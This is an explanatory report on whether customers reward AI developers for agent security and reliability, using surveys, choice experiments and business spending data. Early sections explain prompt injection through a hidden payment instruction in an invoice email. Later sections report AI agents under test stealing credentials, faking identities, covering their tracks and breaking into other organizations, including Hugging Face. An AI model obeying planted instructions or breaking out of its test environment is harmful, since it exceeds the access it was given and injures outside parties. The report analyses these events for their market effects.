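# Market incentives for AI developers to compete on security and reliability

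## What do security and reliability mean for an AI agent, and who pays when they fail?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with limited human supervision, using tools such as a web browser, email account, files or programming environment. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models that run these agents and sell them to businesses, directly or through other companies. Each developer divides limited money, staff and computing time between making agents that can do harder work and making agents that are harder to attack and less prone to error. The market incentive to compete on security and reliability is the extra revenue or avoided loss that a developer can expect from spending on them. Its strength depends on what goes wrong when an agent fails and who bears the cost.

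A furniture importer might connect an agent to its accounts mailbox and its bank. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders, pays the ones that match and answers suppliers' questions. Its capability is the hardest work it can do when it succeeds, such as resolving a shipment dispute that spans forty emails and two currencies. Its reliability is how consistently it does the same task correctly and how dependably the service is available. An agent that can settle the dispute but sometimes pays an invoice twice, or goes offline when payments are due, is capable but unreliable.

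Security is how well an agent resists people who try to misuse it, hijack it or steal from it, and whether it stays within the access its owner gave it. An agent could process every honest invoice correctly for a year and still send money to a thief who worded a request the right way. Security can also fail without an attacker, for instance if an agent that lacks authority to approve a payment uses a manager's password to approve it.

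### Prompt injection

The characteristic attack on an agent like this one is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. For example, a thief emails the importer what looks like a routine invoice. A sentence in it, perhaps in white text on a white background, says that the supplier has changed banks and that payments should go to a new account. A clerk would not see the sentence, or would call the supplier to check. The agent receives the importer's standing instructions and the email as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably shows which parts came from the importer. If the model treats the sentence as an order, the agent uses its legitimate access to make a payment that looks normal to the bank, and the thief doesn't have to break into anything.

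Developers train models to ignore instructions planted by attackers, and testers measure the share of attacks that still work, called the attack success rate. Even a low rate matters because an attacker can try again. If each email has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, a thief who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of getting at least one payment. By contrast, if an agent misreads 1% of invoices by accident, the suppliers it overpays will usually return the money.

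Businesses worry about both security and reliability. The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal* (2026) reported that speakers at a conference complained about agents' blunders as well as their potential for hacking. One speaker showed an agent's chart of the incomes of Europe's top tennis players, which left out Carlos Alcaraz, the world number two. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor, calls such mistakes "invisible errors" because they are plausible enough for people to miss, and says they compound as tasks get longer. Klein has an interest in the matter, since he co-founded a company that sells more reliable models. Dawn Song, a Berkeley specialist in AI and cybersecurity, pointed out that adopting autonomous agents gives hackers more places to attack an organization. For the importer, connecting another mailbox or account makes the agent more useful but also makes a hijacking more damaging.

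### Why capability and reliability come apart

If an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, and a single bad step spoils the result, it will complete the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will complete the task about 90% of the time. To finish half of such tasks, it must make no more than about one error in 145 steps, and to finish 80% of them, no more than about one in 450.

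This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never catches one. An agent that checks its work will do better. But leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take, relying on estimates for some tasks. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve passes through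 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster.

On 8 May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human that long. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* put its 80% horizon at just over three hours, while the technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) gives four. A buyer who wants success four times in five is therefore limited to tasks at most a quarter as long. METR gave 16 hours as a minimum because it considered measurements above that level unreliable with the tasks it had. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only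 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

METR revised its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026 with the publication of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful.

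Paying invoices requires far more than 80% reliability, but METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and the result would be sensitive to the choice of method and to faulty tasks. The fitted curve allows a rough guess. It is p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b), where p is the chance of success, t the time a human needs for the task, T the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the fall. If T is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is three to four hours, the 99% horizon is about four to ten minutes.

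That guess depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the measure's limits that its two-parameter curve does not fit the top and bottom separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, even if it handles easy tasks as well as before. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A 99% figure in that range could easily be several times too high or too low.

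A single success rate also mixes two kinds of failure. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Tasks the model always fails are beyond its capability, and a customer can quickly discover this and keep them for a person. Mixed results are a reliability problem, which is harder for the customer to handle because one success is little evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

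*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this consistency from run to run as one dimension of reliability. It adds robustness (whether performance degrades gracefully when conditions change), predictability (whether the system can recognize when it is likely to fail) and, following industries that set targets for catastrophic failures, the severity of the consequences. The paper treats all four as independent of capability, so a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable. METR's data qualify this a little, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow. Newer models do seem to fail less often on tasks of a given length, but customers also give them longer tasks, and there is still a wide gap between what an agent can do and what it does reliably.

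Figures from inside the AI companies show an even wider gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most office work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research assignments without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The rate was 79% for monitoring model training and 25% for writing the software that runs the models. Naam uses OpenAI's data and a similar release from Google to calculate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

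Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and part of the gap he finds comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the field may work up to ten times faster. Dividing Mythos Preview's 80% horizon by ten would bring it down to about 20 minutes, not far from his figures. But the companies were using newer models by the autumn, and he puts the full gap for those at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

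Any leading model can match an invoice to an order, a task that takes a clerk a few minutes. But if the importer handles 400 invoices a month and the agent gets 99% right, someone still has to find and correct four bad payments. A more capable model is worth little to the importer unless it reduces that number.

### The developer's own security

A developer must also secure its own models and systems, separately from the products it sells. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer must also contain the agents it tests. The Economist described tests in which agents stole credentials, created fake identities and covered their tracks, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a lapse may not make the importer's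 assistant any easier to hijack. The developer loses a trade secret or some of its reputation, and the remaining harm falls on whoever the stolen model or escaped agent reaches, who may never have bought anything from the developer.

### Who loses what

Several parties stand between the developer and the people an agent can harm. A cloud seller, usually a large computing company, may resell access to the developer's model along with its own servers and storage. The deployer, here the importer, is the business that puts the model to use. Deployers often buy a finished assistant from a software firm. The end user, such as the importer's accounts clerk, works with the agent. A bystander has no part in buying or running the agent but can still be harmed by it.

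The table shows two failures along this chain. In one, a prompt injection makes the agent send $40,000 to a thief. In the other, the agent emails a stranger a file with the addresses and bank details of 20,000 of the importer's customers. The amounts are invented, and the table leaves out insurance, refunds and lawsuits.

| Who | Hijacked payment | Leaked customer file |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The importer's fees, if it leaves; staff time on a fix | The same, and some reputation if the leak becomes public |
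| Cloud seller | Its share of those fees | Its share of those fees |
| Deployer (the importer) | Up to $40,000, because it still owes the supplier | An investigation, letters to customers, lost business |
| End user (the clerk) | Time, perhaps blame | Time, perhaps blame |
| Bystander | The supplier waits for its money | Customers face fraud, and hours spent undoing it |

The private loss falls on the parties to the sale, meaning the developer, the cloud seller and the deployer. Nearly all of the loss from the hijacked payment is private. The importer bears most of it, and the developer is affected only if the importer leaves, demands a lower price or would have paid more for a safer agent. The external loss, which economists call an externality, falls on people outside the sale, so neither the seller nor the buyer has a reason to count it when they agree on a price.

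The leaked file may cost others more than it costs the importer. Suppose the leak costs the importer $200,000 and its customers a total of $600,000, and a more secure agent would cut the yearly chance of such a leak from 2% to 1%. The improvement is worth $2,000 a year to the importer (1% of $200,000) and $8,000 a year to everyone together. If the more secure agent costs an extra $5,000 a year, an importer that considers only its own losses will turn it down.

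## Will customers pay more for a more secure and reliable agent?

In the example of the leaked customer file, a more secure agent was worth $2,000 a year to the importer, because that was the loss it could expect to avoid. Economists use the term willingness to pay for the most a buyer would give up for a feature, in money or in some other quality of the product. Real buyers rarely know the odds of a leak, so researchers have to infer their willingness to pay. They can ask people what they would choose (stated preference) or watch what people buy (revealed preference). Asking is easier, and much of the evidence on AI products comes from studies that do so.

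### What business buyers say they want

For *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American managers and executives who influence their firms' decisions. In July 2026, it asked them how important each of 12 factors was in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Two-thirds of the respondents came from businesses of all sizes, most with fewer than 100 employees. Another 500 came from companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, and 500 from companies with at least 5,000.

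At the largest companies, 78% of respondents called the accuracy and quality of outputs "very important". Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75%, followed by legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73%. The survey's margin of error for this group is four points, so the order of these three factors means little. Total cost was clearly lower at 52%, eighth of the 12 factors. It came last at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, at 45%, and sixth among businesses of all sizes.

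Morning Consult also asked companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year why they did so. Among the largest companies, 49% gave better quality or performance as a major reason, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance, and 22% gave lower cost. Among the next-largest, quality and security tied at 65%. These answers are closer to behavior because they concern decisions that companies had already made. But respondents could name several major reasons, and managers may favor prudent-sounding reasons when they recall past purchases. Companies also seldom dropped a supplier when they made a change. Over the year, 44% of the largest companies added at least one platform and 5% cut the number they used.

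Morning Consult sells access to panels of business decision makers and advertises that service at the end of the article. It benefits when people quote its results, but it has no obvious stake in whether buyers favor security.

The sponsor of another survey does have a stake in the market. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the views of 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Wang, Kahl and Xu disclose that their employer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has invested in OpenAI. The executives came from a vendor's database, not a random sample, and the firm warns that companies with more advanced uses of AI may be over-represented.

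These executives mentioned trust mainly when explaining which kinds of supplier they would deal with. About 65% preferred established software companies when they had the choice, citing trust, easier integration and easier purchasing. About 80% were comfortable using models hosted by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. Over a third preferred closed models, which developers keep on their own or their partners' servers. Wang and colleagues were surprised that data security was one of the reasons.

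When explaining where the money went, the executives credited Anthropic's lead in software development and data analysis to rapid gains in its models' capabilities. Where closed models cost more overall than open ones, Wang and colleagues concluded that the capability gap justified the difference. They report no equivalent premium for security. The survey wasn't designed to look for one, but its results are consistent with buyers using security to help decide which vendors to consider and capability to help decide which to pay.

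### Security budgets

A company can also show that it cares about security by budgeting for it. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026), published for a16z in October after the attack on Hugging Face, surveyed 100 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 87% expected cybersecurity spending to rise, mainly because attackers were using AI and because their companies' AI systems gave attackers more ways in. The seven most popular projects for 2027 all involved AI. Using AI to handle security alerts was most often ranked first, while some companies put protecting their own AI systems first. Because a16z invests in technology startups, some of its companies would benefit if budgets grew as predicted.

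Recent budgets have been tighter than that forecast. Average security budgets grew by 4% in 2025, half the previous year's rate and the slowest in five years, according to *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025). In the same research, 47% of security chiefs got an increase, down from 62%, and 39% had flat budgets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*. IANS sells advice to security teams and Artico recruits their executives, so both have an interest in showing that teams need more money. In a 2026 benchmark by an association of retail and hospitality companies, more than half of respondents expected an increase, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*. These samples differ too much to show a trend, and security chiefs' expectations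 for next year's budget are weak evidence of what finance departments will approve.

Even if customers spend more on agent security, the money may not go to a developer that has made its model harder to hijack. Zhang and Colby found that most of the additional spending would go to tools, many of which come from companies other than the model's developer. A business that uses software to monitor its agents may see less need to pay extra for an agent that resists attacks on its own. The extra cost of a more secure agent would also tend to come out of the AI budget, where it competes with spending on capability. That budget is growing quickly. The companies surveyed by Wang and colleagues spent an average of about $7 million on language models and expected to spend $11.6 million the next year.

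### Why "very important" is not a price

None of these surveys required buyers to make trade-offs. An executive can rate accuracy, security, compliance and cost all as very important, and many must have done so, since a majority at the largest companies gave each one that rating. These ratings don't show whether an executive would still choose the more secure agent if it cost 20% more or failed at a tenth of the work.

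A feature can be important to buyers without affecting which product they choose. To decide which features of smart cameras and weather stations to test, Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Security Update Labels*, asked shoppers how important each feature was and how much products differed in it, then multiplied the two scores. A feature that every buyer needs and every product offers gets a low combined score because it can't help anyone choose.

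Many companies may treat security as a minimum requirement. Suppose a procurement department rejects any AI platform that lacks a recognized security certificate, finds that all the leading platforms have one, and then chooses among them on quality. Its staff could truthfully call security very important without ever paying extra for more of it. Developers would have a strong reason to get the certificate but little reason to exceed its requirements.

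The wording of the surveys is also ambiguous. "Security, privacy and data handling" could mean resistance to prompt injection, a promise not to train models on customers' files, or a guarantee that the files stay in one country. A supplier can provide the last two with a contract and some engineering, without making its agent any harder to trick.

A better test would offer the importer's manager a choice between two agents. Agent A settles 90% of shipment disputes, obeys 2% of malicious emails and costs $1,000 a month. Agent B settles 80%, obeys 0.1% and costs $1,400. By repeating the choice enough times with different numbers, a researcher could work out how much money or capability the manager would give up for security. None of the surveys above includes such a test. Researchers have run them on consumers, though, and the results give some idea of what a business version might show.

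### A choice experiment with AI assistants

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Zou recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. In June 2026, each person made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers included sponsored content. Each choice was paired with a type of task the person already used AI for, and some tasks involved more sensitive information than others.

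Zou varied the prices and features independently, which made it possible to separate their effects. The analysis uses a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices. It gives each plan a score:

V = b₁ × Review + b₂ × Training + b₃ × Ads + b₄ × Price

Review is 1 if people read the conversations and 0 if they don't, and the next two variables work the same way. The b's measure how strongly each feature attracts or repels buyers. The model adds a random term for everything else that might sway a person, which leads to a simple formula for the chance of choosing plan A over plan B:

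P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

If the two scores are equal, half of people choose each plan. The researcher then finds the b's that best fit the choices people made.

We can convert a b into dollars by comparing two plans that are identical except that reviewers read conversations under plan A, and plan B costs d dollars more. Review changes plan A's score by b₁, and the higher price changes plan B's by b₄ × d. People split evenly when these changes are equal, so d = b₁ / b₄. In Zou's data, d was $11.20 a month, the extra charge at which a private plan's predicted advantage over one with human review disappears.

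| Feature of the plan | Value per month | Share of choices made mainly for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | | 38% |

People valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they didn't consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. The value they placed on avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35, while their dislike of advertising hardly changed. This pattern makes the results more believable, because people guessing at random would have no reason to pay more to protect a medical question than a recipe.

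The dollar amounts are less dependable than the order. Nobody paid anything, and Zou describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices. The analysis also leaves out cases where people took neither plan, so it describes only those willing to take one. And a conditional logit model gives everyone the same b's, so it can't show whether an average of $11.20 comes from a large group who would each pay about that much, or from a minority who feel strongly and a majority who barely care. A developer deciding whether to charge $10 for a private plan would need to know which is true.

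Zou works for Profound, which sells companies information about how their brands appear in AI answers. Profound has an interest in research on how people use assistants, and perhaps in what they think of advertising in them, but it has no clear reason to inflate the price of avoiding human review.

The experiment measured what people would pay for privacy, not for resistance to attack. A plan with no human reviewers, training or advertising could still run an agent that obeys a malicious email. Human review is also easy to picture and under the company's control, while the chance that an unknown attacker will succeed is harder to imagine, and a company can't promise to remove it. People valued privacy more as sensitivity rose, which suggests they would pay more for protection when an agent handles their bank account than when it suggests a film, but how much more is a guess.

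### Trust and market share

Zou also asked people to rank the companies' assistants by trustworthiness. Of the 592 people who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Among those who ranked both Claude and Google's Gemini, 66% put Claude higher. Yet only 7% of users relied on Claude as their main assistant, against 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

Trust doesn't seem to decide which assistant people use, judging by those figures. This is partly because few people had used the more trusted product. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Among non-users, the share was 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. A developer with a good record but a less familiar name may therefore get little credit for that record until people try its product.

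The survey doesn't show that using Claude made people trust it. People who already admired Anthropic would be more likely to try its assistant, and Zou notes that the survey can't separate the two explanations. The ranking question also didn't mention security, so people may have been thinking of privacy, accuracy or the company's public image.

Claude's share was much higher for some kinds of work, such as coding, where it was the main assistant for 33% of tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Its advantage was concentrated in coding, which rewards capability and reliability because the code has to run. If users had chosen based on trust, they should have favored Claude for every kind of task, including personal advice.

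### Prices for security on home devices

Experiments on internet-connected home devices come closer to measuring what people will pay for security itself. Buyers of these cameras, thermostats and televisions, like buyers of AI agents, can see what the product does but not how easily someone could break into it. Researchers have tested whether people would pay more if the packaging carried a security label.

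Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, ran a choice experiment with 2,918 British adults. For each of two devices, participants chose ten times among three versions or none. The versions differed in price, functions (standard or premium), and whether they carried a label. The researchers assigned each person one of seven labels. Some gave a grade from A to G, like energy efficiency labels, one was a seal of approval, and the others listed how long the maker would supply security updates and whether it shared personal data.

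Participants in this experiment would pay more for security, but usually not as much as for better functions. They would pay about £48 more for a camera with better functions, such as sharper video and motion detection, and £148 more for a better television. Two of the information labels were worth about as much as the better functions on every device except televisions. Apart from the grade G label, which lowered what people would pay, the other labels were worth between 27% and 63% as much as the better functions, averaging 40%. At that average, a label would add about £19 to the value of a camera that normally costs £100.

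Some of that premium may have been for the label and not the security. One information label roughly doubled the odds that people would choose a device over one with no label, even though it disclosed a short period of updates and a maker that shared customers' data. People may have reasoned that an unlabeled device was probably worse, or the official-looking label may have reassured them. If buyers of AI agents behave the same way, a developer could earn much of the premium by labeling its agent without doing much to make it secure.

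Morgner and colleagues tested a narrower promise, guaranteed security updates, on more than 1,400 Germans. The products varied in price, in features such as video resolution or battery life, and in whether updates were guaranteed for two years, six years or not at all. For a home camera, the length of the guarantee accounted for 31% of the influence on people's choices, at least twice as much as any other feature. For a weather station, which people saw as a smaller security risk, it accounted for 20%.

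These percentages measure how much a buyer's preference changes between the best and worst versions of each feature, so they depend on which versions the study offered. Prices ranged only from €100 to €160. If they had gone up to €400, price would have mattered more and updates less. The difference between the products is more informative than either percentage, and it agrees with Zou's finding that people value protection more when they have more to lose. It suggests that customers would pay a bigger premium for security in an agent with access to payments than in one that only summarizes documents.

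Morgner and colleagues also gave a reason the premium might be too small. In 2016 attackers used thousands of hijacked home devices in Latin America to disrupt American internet services, and the researchers asked why a Latin American shopper would pay more to protect businesses in the United States. An agent's owner has similarly little reason to pay to protect strangers whose details are in the agent's files.

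Device labels are an imperfect guide to AI agents for other reasons too. A device maker can keep a promise to supply updates until 2030, and customers can check whether it did. An agent's resistance to prompt injection, however, can fall when attackers find a new method, even if the developer keeps working on it. A company also pays for an agent every month, while a camera buyer pays once, so the company can compare the extra charge with the problems it has had so far.

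### What people would pay an agent to do

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 American adults. Each person read descriptions of nine tasks an agent could do, one from each of nine areas of life, such as booking travel, managing money or handling appointments. For each task, they said how much they would trust an agent with it and typed in how much they would pay, either once or every month.

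The median offer was only $10 for a one-time service and $5 a month for a subscription. In about 30% of cases, people said they would pay nothing. Offers were highest for work tasks, with medians of $15 for a one-time service and about $9 a month for a subscription. A few people gave enormous figures, up to $200,000, so the median is a better guide than the average, and typed-in prices are somewhat suspect.

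Each additional point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, raised the odds that a person would offer to pay by about 45% for a one-time service and 52% for a subscription. Among people who offered something, those with more trust did not offer significantly more. People who thought an agent would save them money were also more likely to pay, and each extra point of expected savings went with an offer about 17% higher for a one-time service.

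A more trustworthy agent could win more customers at the going price, even if they wouldn't pay extra for it. This can be profitable, since serving more customers may bring in more revenue than charging a premium. However, Wheeler and colleagues measured only associations. Optimistic people might both trust agents more and be more willing to pay, in which case making an agent more trustworthy would have a smaller effect than the measured association.

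Worries about personal data made no significant difference to whether people would pay. Among those who would, people offered about 8% more for a one-time service with each additional point of concern. The result for subscriptions was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. Perhaps worried people expect to pay for better protection, but Wheeler and colleagues didn't test this by offering them a more protected version.

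Many people wanted to keep some control over what the agent did. One was happy for it to find an appointment but wanted to approve the time before it booked. For small jobs, customers may prefer to protect themselves with a quick check like this rather than pay a higher price. But a company processing thousands of transactions would lose much of the saving from using an agent if it had to check each one.

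### From what people say to what they pay

Most of these studies may overstate what people would pay, because the purchases are hypothetical and survey respondents like to appear careful. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* that earlier research had found that shoppers would consider security but lacked evidence that they would pay more for it. Johnson and colleagues warned their participants about the tendency to overstate and asked them to choose as they would in real life. Such warnings may help, but participants received the same £1 whatever they chose.

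Researchers can use a bidding rule to attach real money to people's answers about what they would pay. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants could earn $0.50 if they completed a task successfully with an AI tool. They entered the most they would pay to use it, and the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price and used the tool. Because a person's bid decides whether they buy but not what they pay, they have nothing to gain by bidding above or below what the tool is worth to them. If participants are indifferent to risk, someone who bids $0.25 expects the tool to work about half the time, and a tool that works 90% of the time is worth five cents more than one that works 80% of the time.

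Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, used this rule to measure how much people would pay for protection against data leaks. Their 610 participants played a shopping game for coins worth two cents each. A standard basket of products earned 20 coins. A basket personalized by an AI system earned 35, but participants had to share personal data, which could leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. A leak added 30 coins to the price of something they wanted to buy later. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced the same odds of a 30-coin charge from a lottery instead of a leak. Everyone then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round by identifying the safe AI systems.

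The bids averaged close to 15 coins, or 30 cents. Participants who had chosen the personalized basket bid 17.7 coins on average, which is more than the label could be worth in money, because they could avoid the risk by taking the standard basket and giving up 15 coins. Erlei and colleagues concluded that people will pay extra for certainty about privacy. But the rules allowed bids from zero to 30, so a participant who didn't follow the instructions and picked the middle would also have bid 15. The comparison group bid about as much to avoid the lottery, which suggests that participants were bidding mostly to avoid a financial loss and not for privacy itself.

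After learning that their data had leaked, participants raised their bids by about three to four coins, while people who lost the lottery didn't raise theirs. The increase was worth six or seven cents on a bid of about 30 cents, which is sizable for such a small game. Companies may also be willing to pay more after a real security failure.

The threat of a leak also made people less likely to use the AI system at all when they didn't know the exact odds. When participants knew that the chance was 30%, about half used the personalized basket, whether the risk came from a leak or a lottery. When they knew only the range, 56% of the lottery group used it, compared with 42% of those whose personal preferences might leak and 34% of those whose age, gender and income might leak. A developer that can't or won't say how secure its product is may lose customers who would have accepted a known risk.

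Outside the laboratory, people who say they care about privacy often do little to protect it. Erlei and colleagues cite field experiments in which many consumers refused to pay even modest amounts for more private options. People also tend to ask for a lot of money to reveal a fact about themselves but refuse to pay a little to keep it secret. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of AI users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

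The gap between those last two figures is smaller than it looks because most people use AI assistants for free. Only 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's had a paid plan, including those whose employer or school provided it. The 18% who have paid for privacy are therefore a substantial share of paying users. Some of them may have bought a plan for other reasons and then found that it offered better privacy, so the share who paid for privacy may be overstated.

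The gap could also arise because people don't value privacy much when it costs money, or because they don't know what they are buying. Zou favors the second explanation, since about 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Users who did know had taken 0.34 more steps to protect themselves on average, twice the difference associated with being one point more concerned on a five-point scale. But people who care enough to protect themselves are also more likely to look up the policy, and a survey can't show which came first. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues is better evidence that information matters, because participants with a fully reliable label available were prepared to pay for it. Johnson and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for doubt, since many shoppers welcomed a label that contained bad news.

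A trusted way to compare products could reveal existing demand for security and reliability if customers lack information, but it would change little if they don't care enough to pay.

### Which buyers would pay, and for what

Reliability should be easier to sell than security, as the importer's case illustrates. Suppose each of its four bad payments a month costs $60 to find and correct. An agent that makes one mistake instead of four saves $180 a month, and the importer can see the difference in its accounts by the end of the first quarter. Suppose also that each year there is a 2% chance that an attacker steals $40,000 through the agent. Halving that chance is worth $400 a year, or about $33 a month. But in 98 years out of 100 the importer would have lost nothing with the cheaper agent, so it would see no return on the extra money it paid.

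This is different for large companies. A bank running 1,000 such agents, each facing the same risk, should expect about 20 thefts a year, costing $800,000. Theft is then a regular expense, and an agent that halved it would be worth up to $400,000 a year to the bank. Large companies also have security staff to ask questions and regulators to satisfy. So the strongest demand for more secure agents should come from large businesses whose agents can move money or read confidential records. This is an inference from costs and from the surveys. Experiments with consumers support only part of it, that people pay more when they have more at stake.

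Smaller businesses and individuals are more likely to pay for an agent that saves them time or money. They expect it to be secure but assume someone else has checked. Some consumers would pay a few dollars a month for clear promises about who reads their conversations, particularly on sensitive subjects. It is fairly clear that developers lose customers when their security is visibly lacking, since the business surveys and the experiments with real money agree on that. It is much less certain that making an agent more resistant to attacks than buyers already expect would bring in enough revenue to cover the expense.

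## Did customers leave after the security failures of 2026?

Surveys and experiments can only suggest what buyers would do. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two AI developers with the most paying customers among American businesses, both had to explain why their agents had broken into other organizations. If buyers care about security as much as they say, some should have left, spent less or moved work to a competitor. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because they can compare sellers before and after a shock that no researcher arranged.

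### What became public

OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Some of the breaches dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

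Both failures happened in the developers' own testing, when their agents broke into other organizations' systems. Neither involved a hijacked customer agent or the loss of files that customers had entrusted to a developer. The importer would have had no direct loss, but it did learn that the developers had trouble containing their own agents. The events of July therefore test whether customers punish a developer for carelessness that harms someone else, which is a harder test than whether they leave after being harmed themselves.

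### Who kept paying

The best public record of what American businesses buy comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for its customers. Ramp counts how many of them paid each AI developer in a given month. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) describes the current method, which covers card and invoice payments by more than 70,000 businesses. Ramp changed the method for that release, so the shares it published before May can't be compared with later ones.

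| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Change (points) | Paid OpenAI | Change (points) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | −0.1 | |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 | US government briefly blocks Claude Fable 5 |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 | Hugging Face attack; Anthropic discloses three breaches |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | +0.1 | |
| September | 43.8% | +0.3 | 40.6% | +1.1 | OpenAI begins rolling out GPT-6 Astra |
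| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | 0.0 | |

Neither developer's share fell in any month after the July disclosures. OpenAI's share barely moved in July and August, but it had also been flat in May and June. Anthropic gained 1.5 points more than OpenAI in June, 0.9 more in July and 0.25 more in August, and in September OpenAI gained 0.9 more than Anthropic. If businesses had been leaving OpenAI for Anthropic because of the Hugging Face incident, the difference in Anthropic's favor should have widened.

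Customers seem a little more likely to have punished Anthropic, whose gains shrank to almost nothing in the two months after its disclosure. However, those gains had been shrinking since May, and in October they returned to July's pace with no obvious change in Anthropic's reputation for security.

Small movements in these figures mean little because Ramp revises earlier months as more payments come in. It first put OpenAI's August share at 39.8%, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reported a rise of 1.12 points to 40.6% in September, which implies that the August share was about 39.5%. That revision is as large as OpenAI's gain over July and August combined. If 1% of OpenAI's customers had left over the Hugging Face attack, its share would have fallen by 0.4 points, and new customers could easily have hidden the loss. A 5% loss would have lowered its share by two points and would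 almost certainly have been visible, so the data rule out a loss that large.

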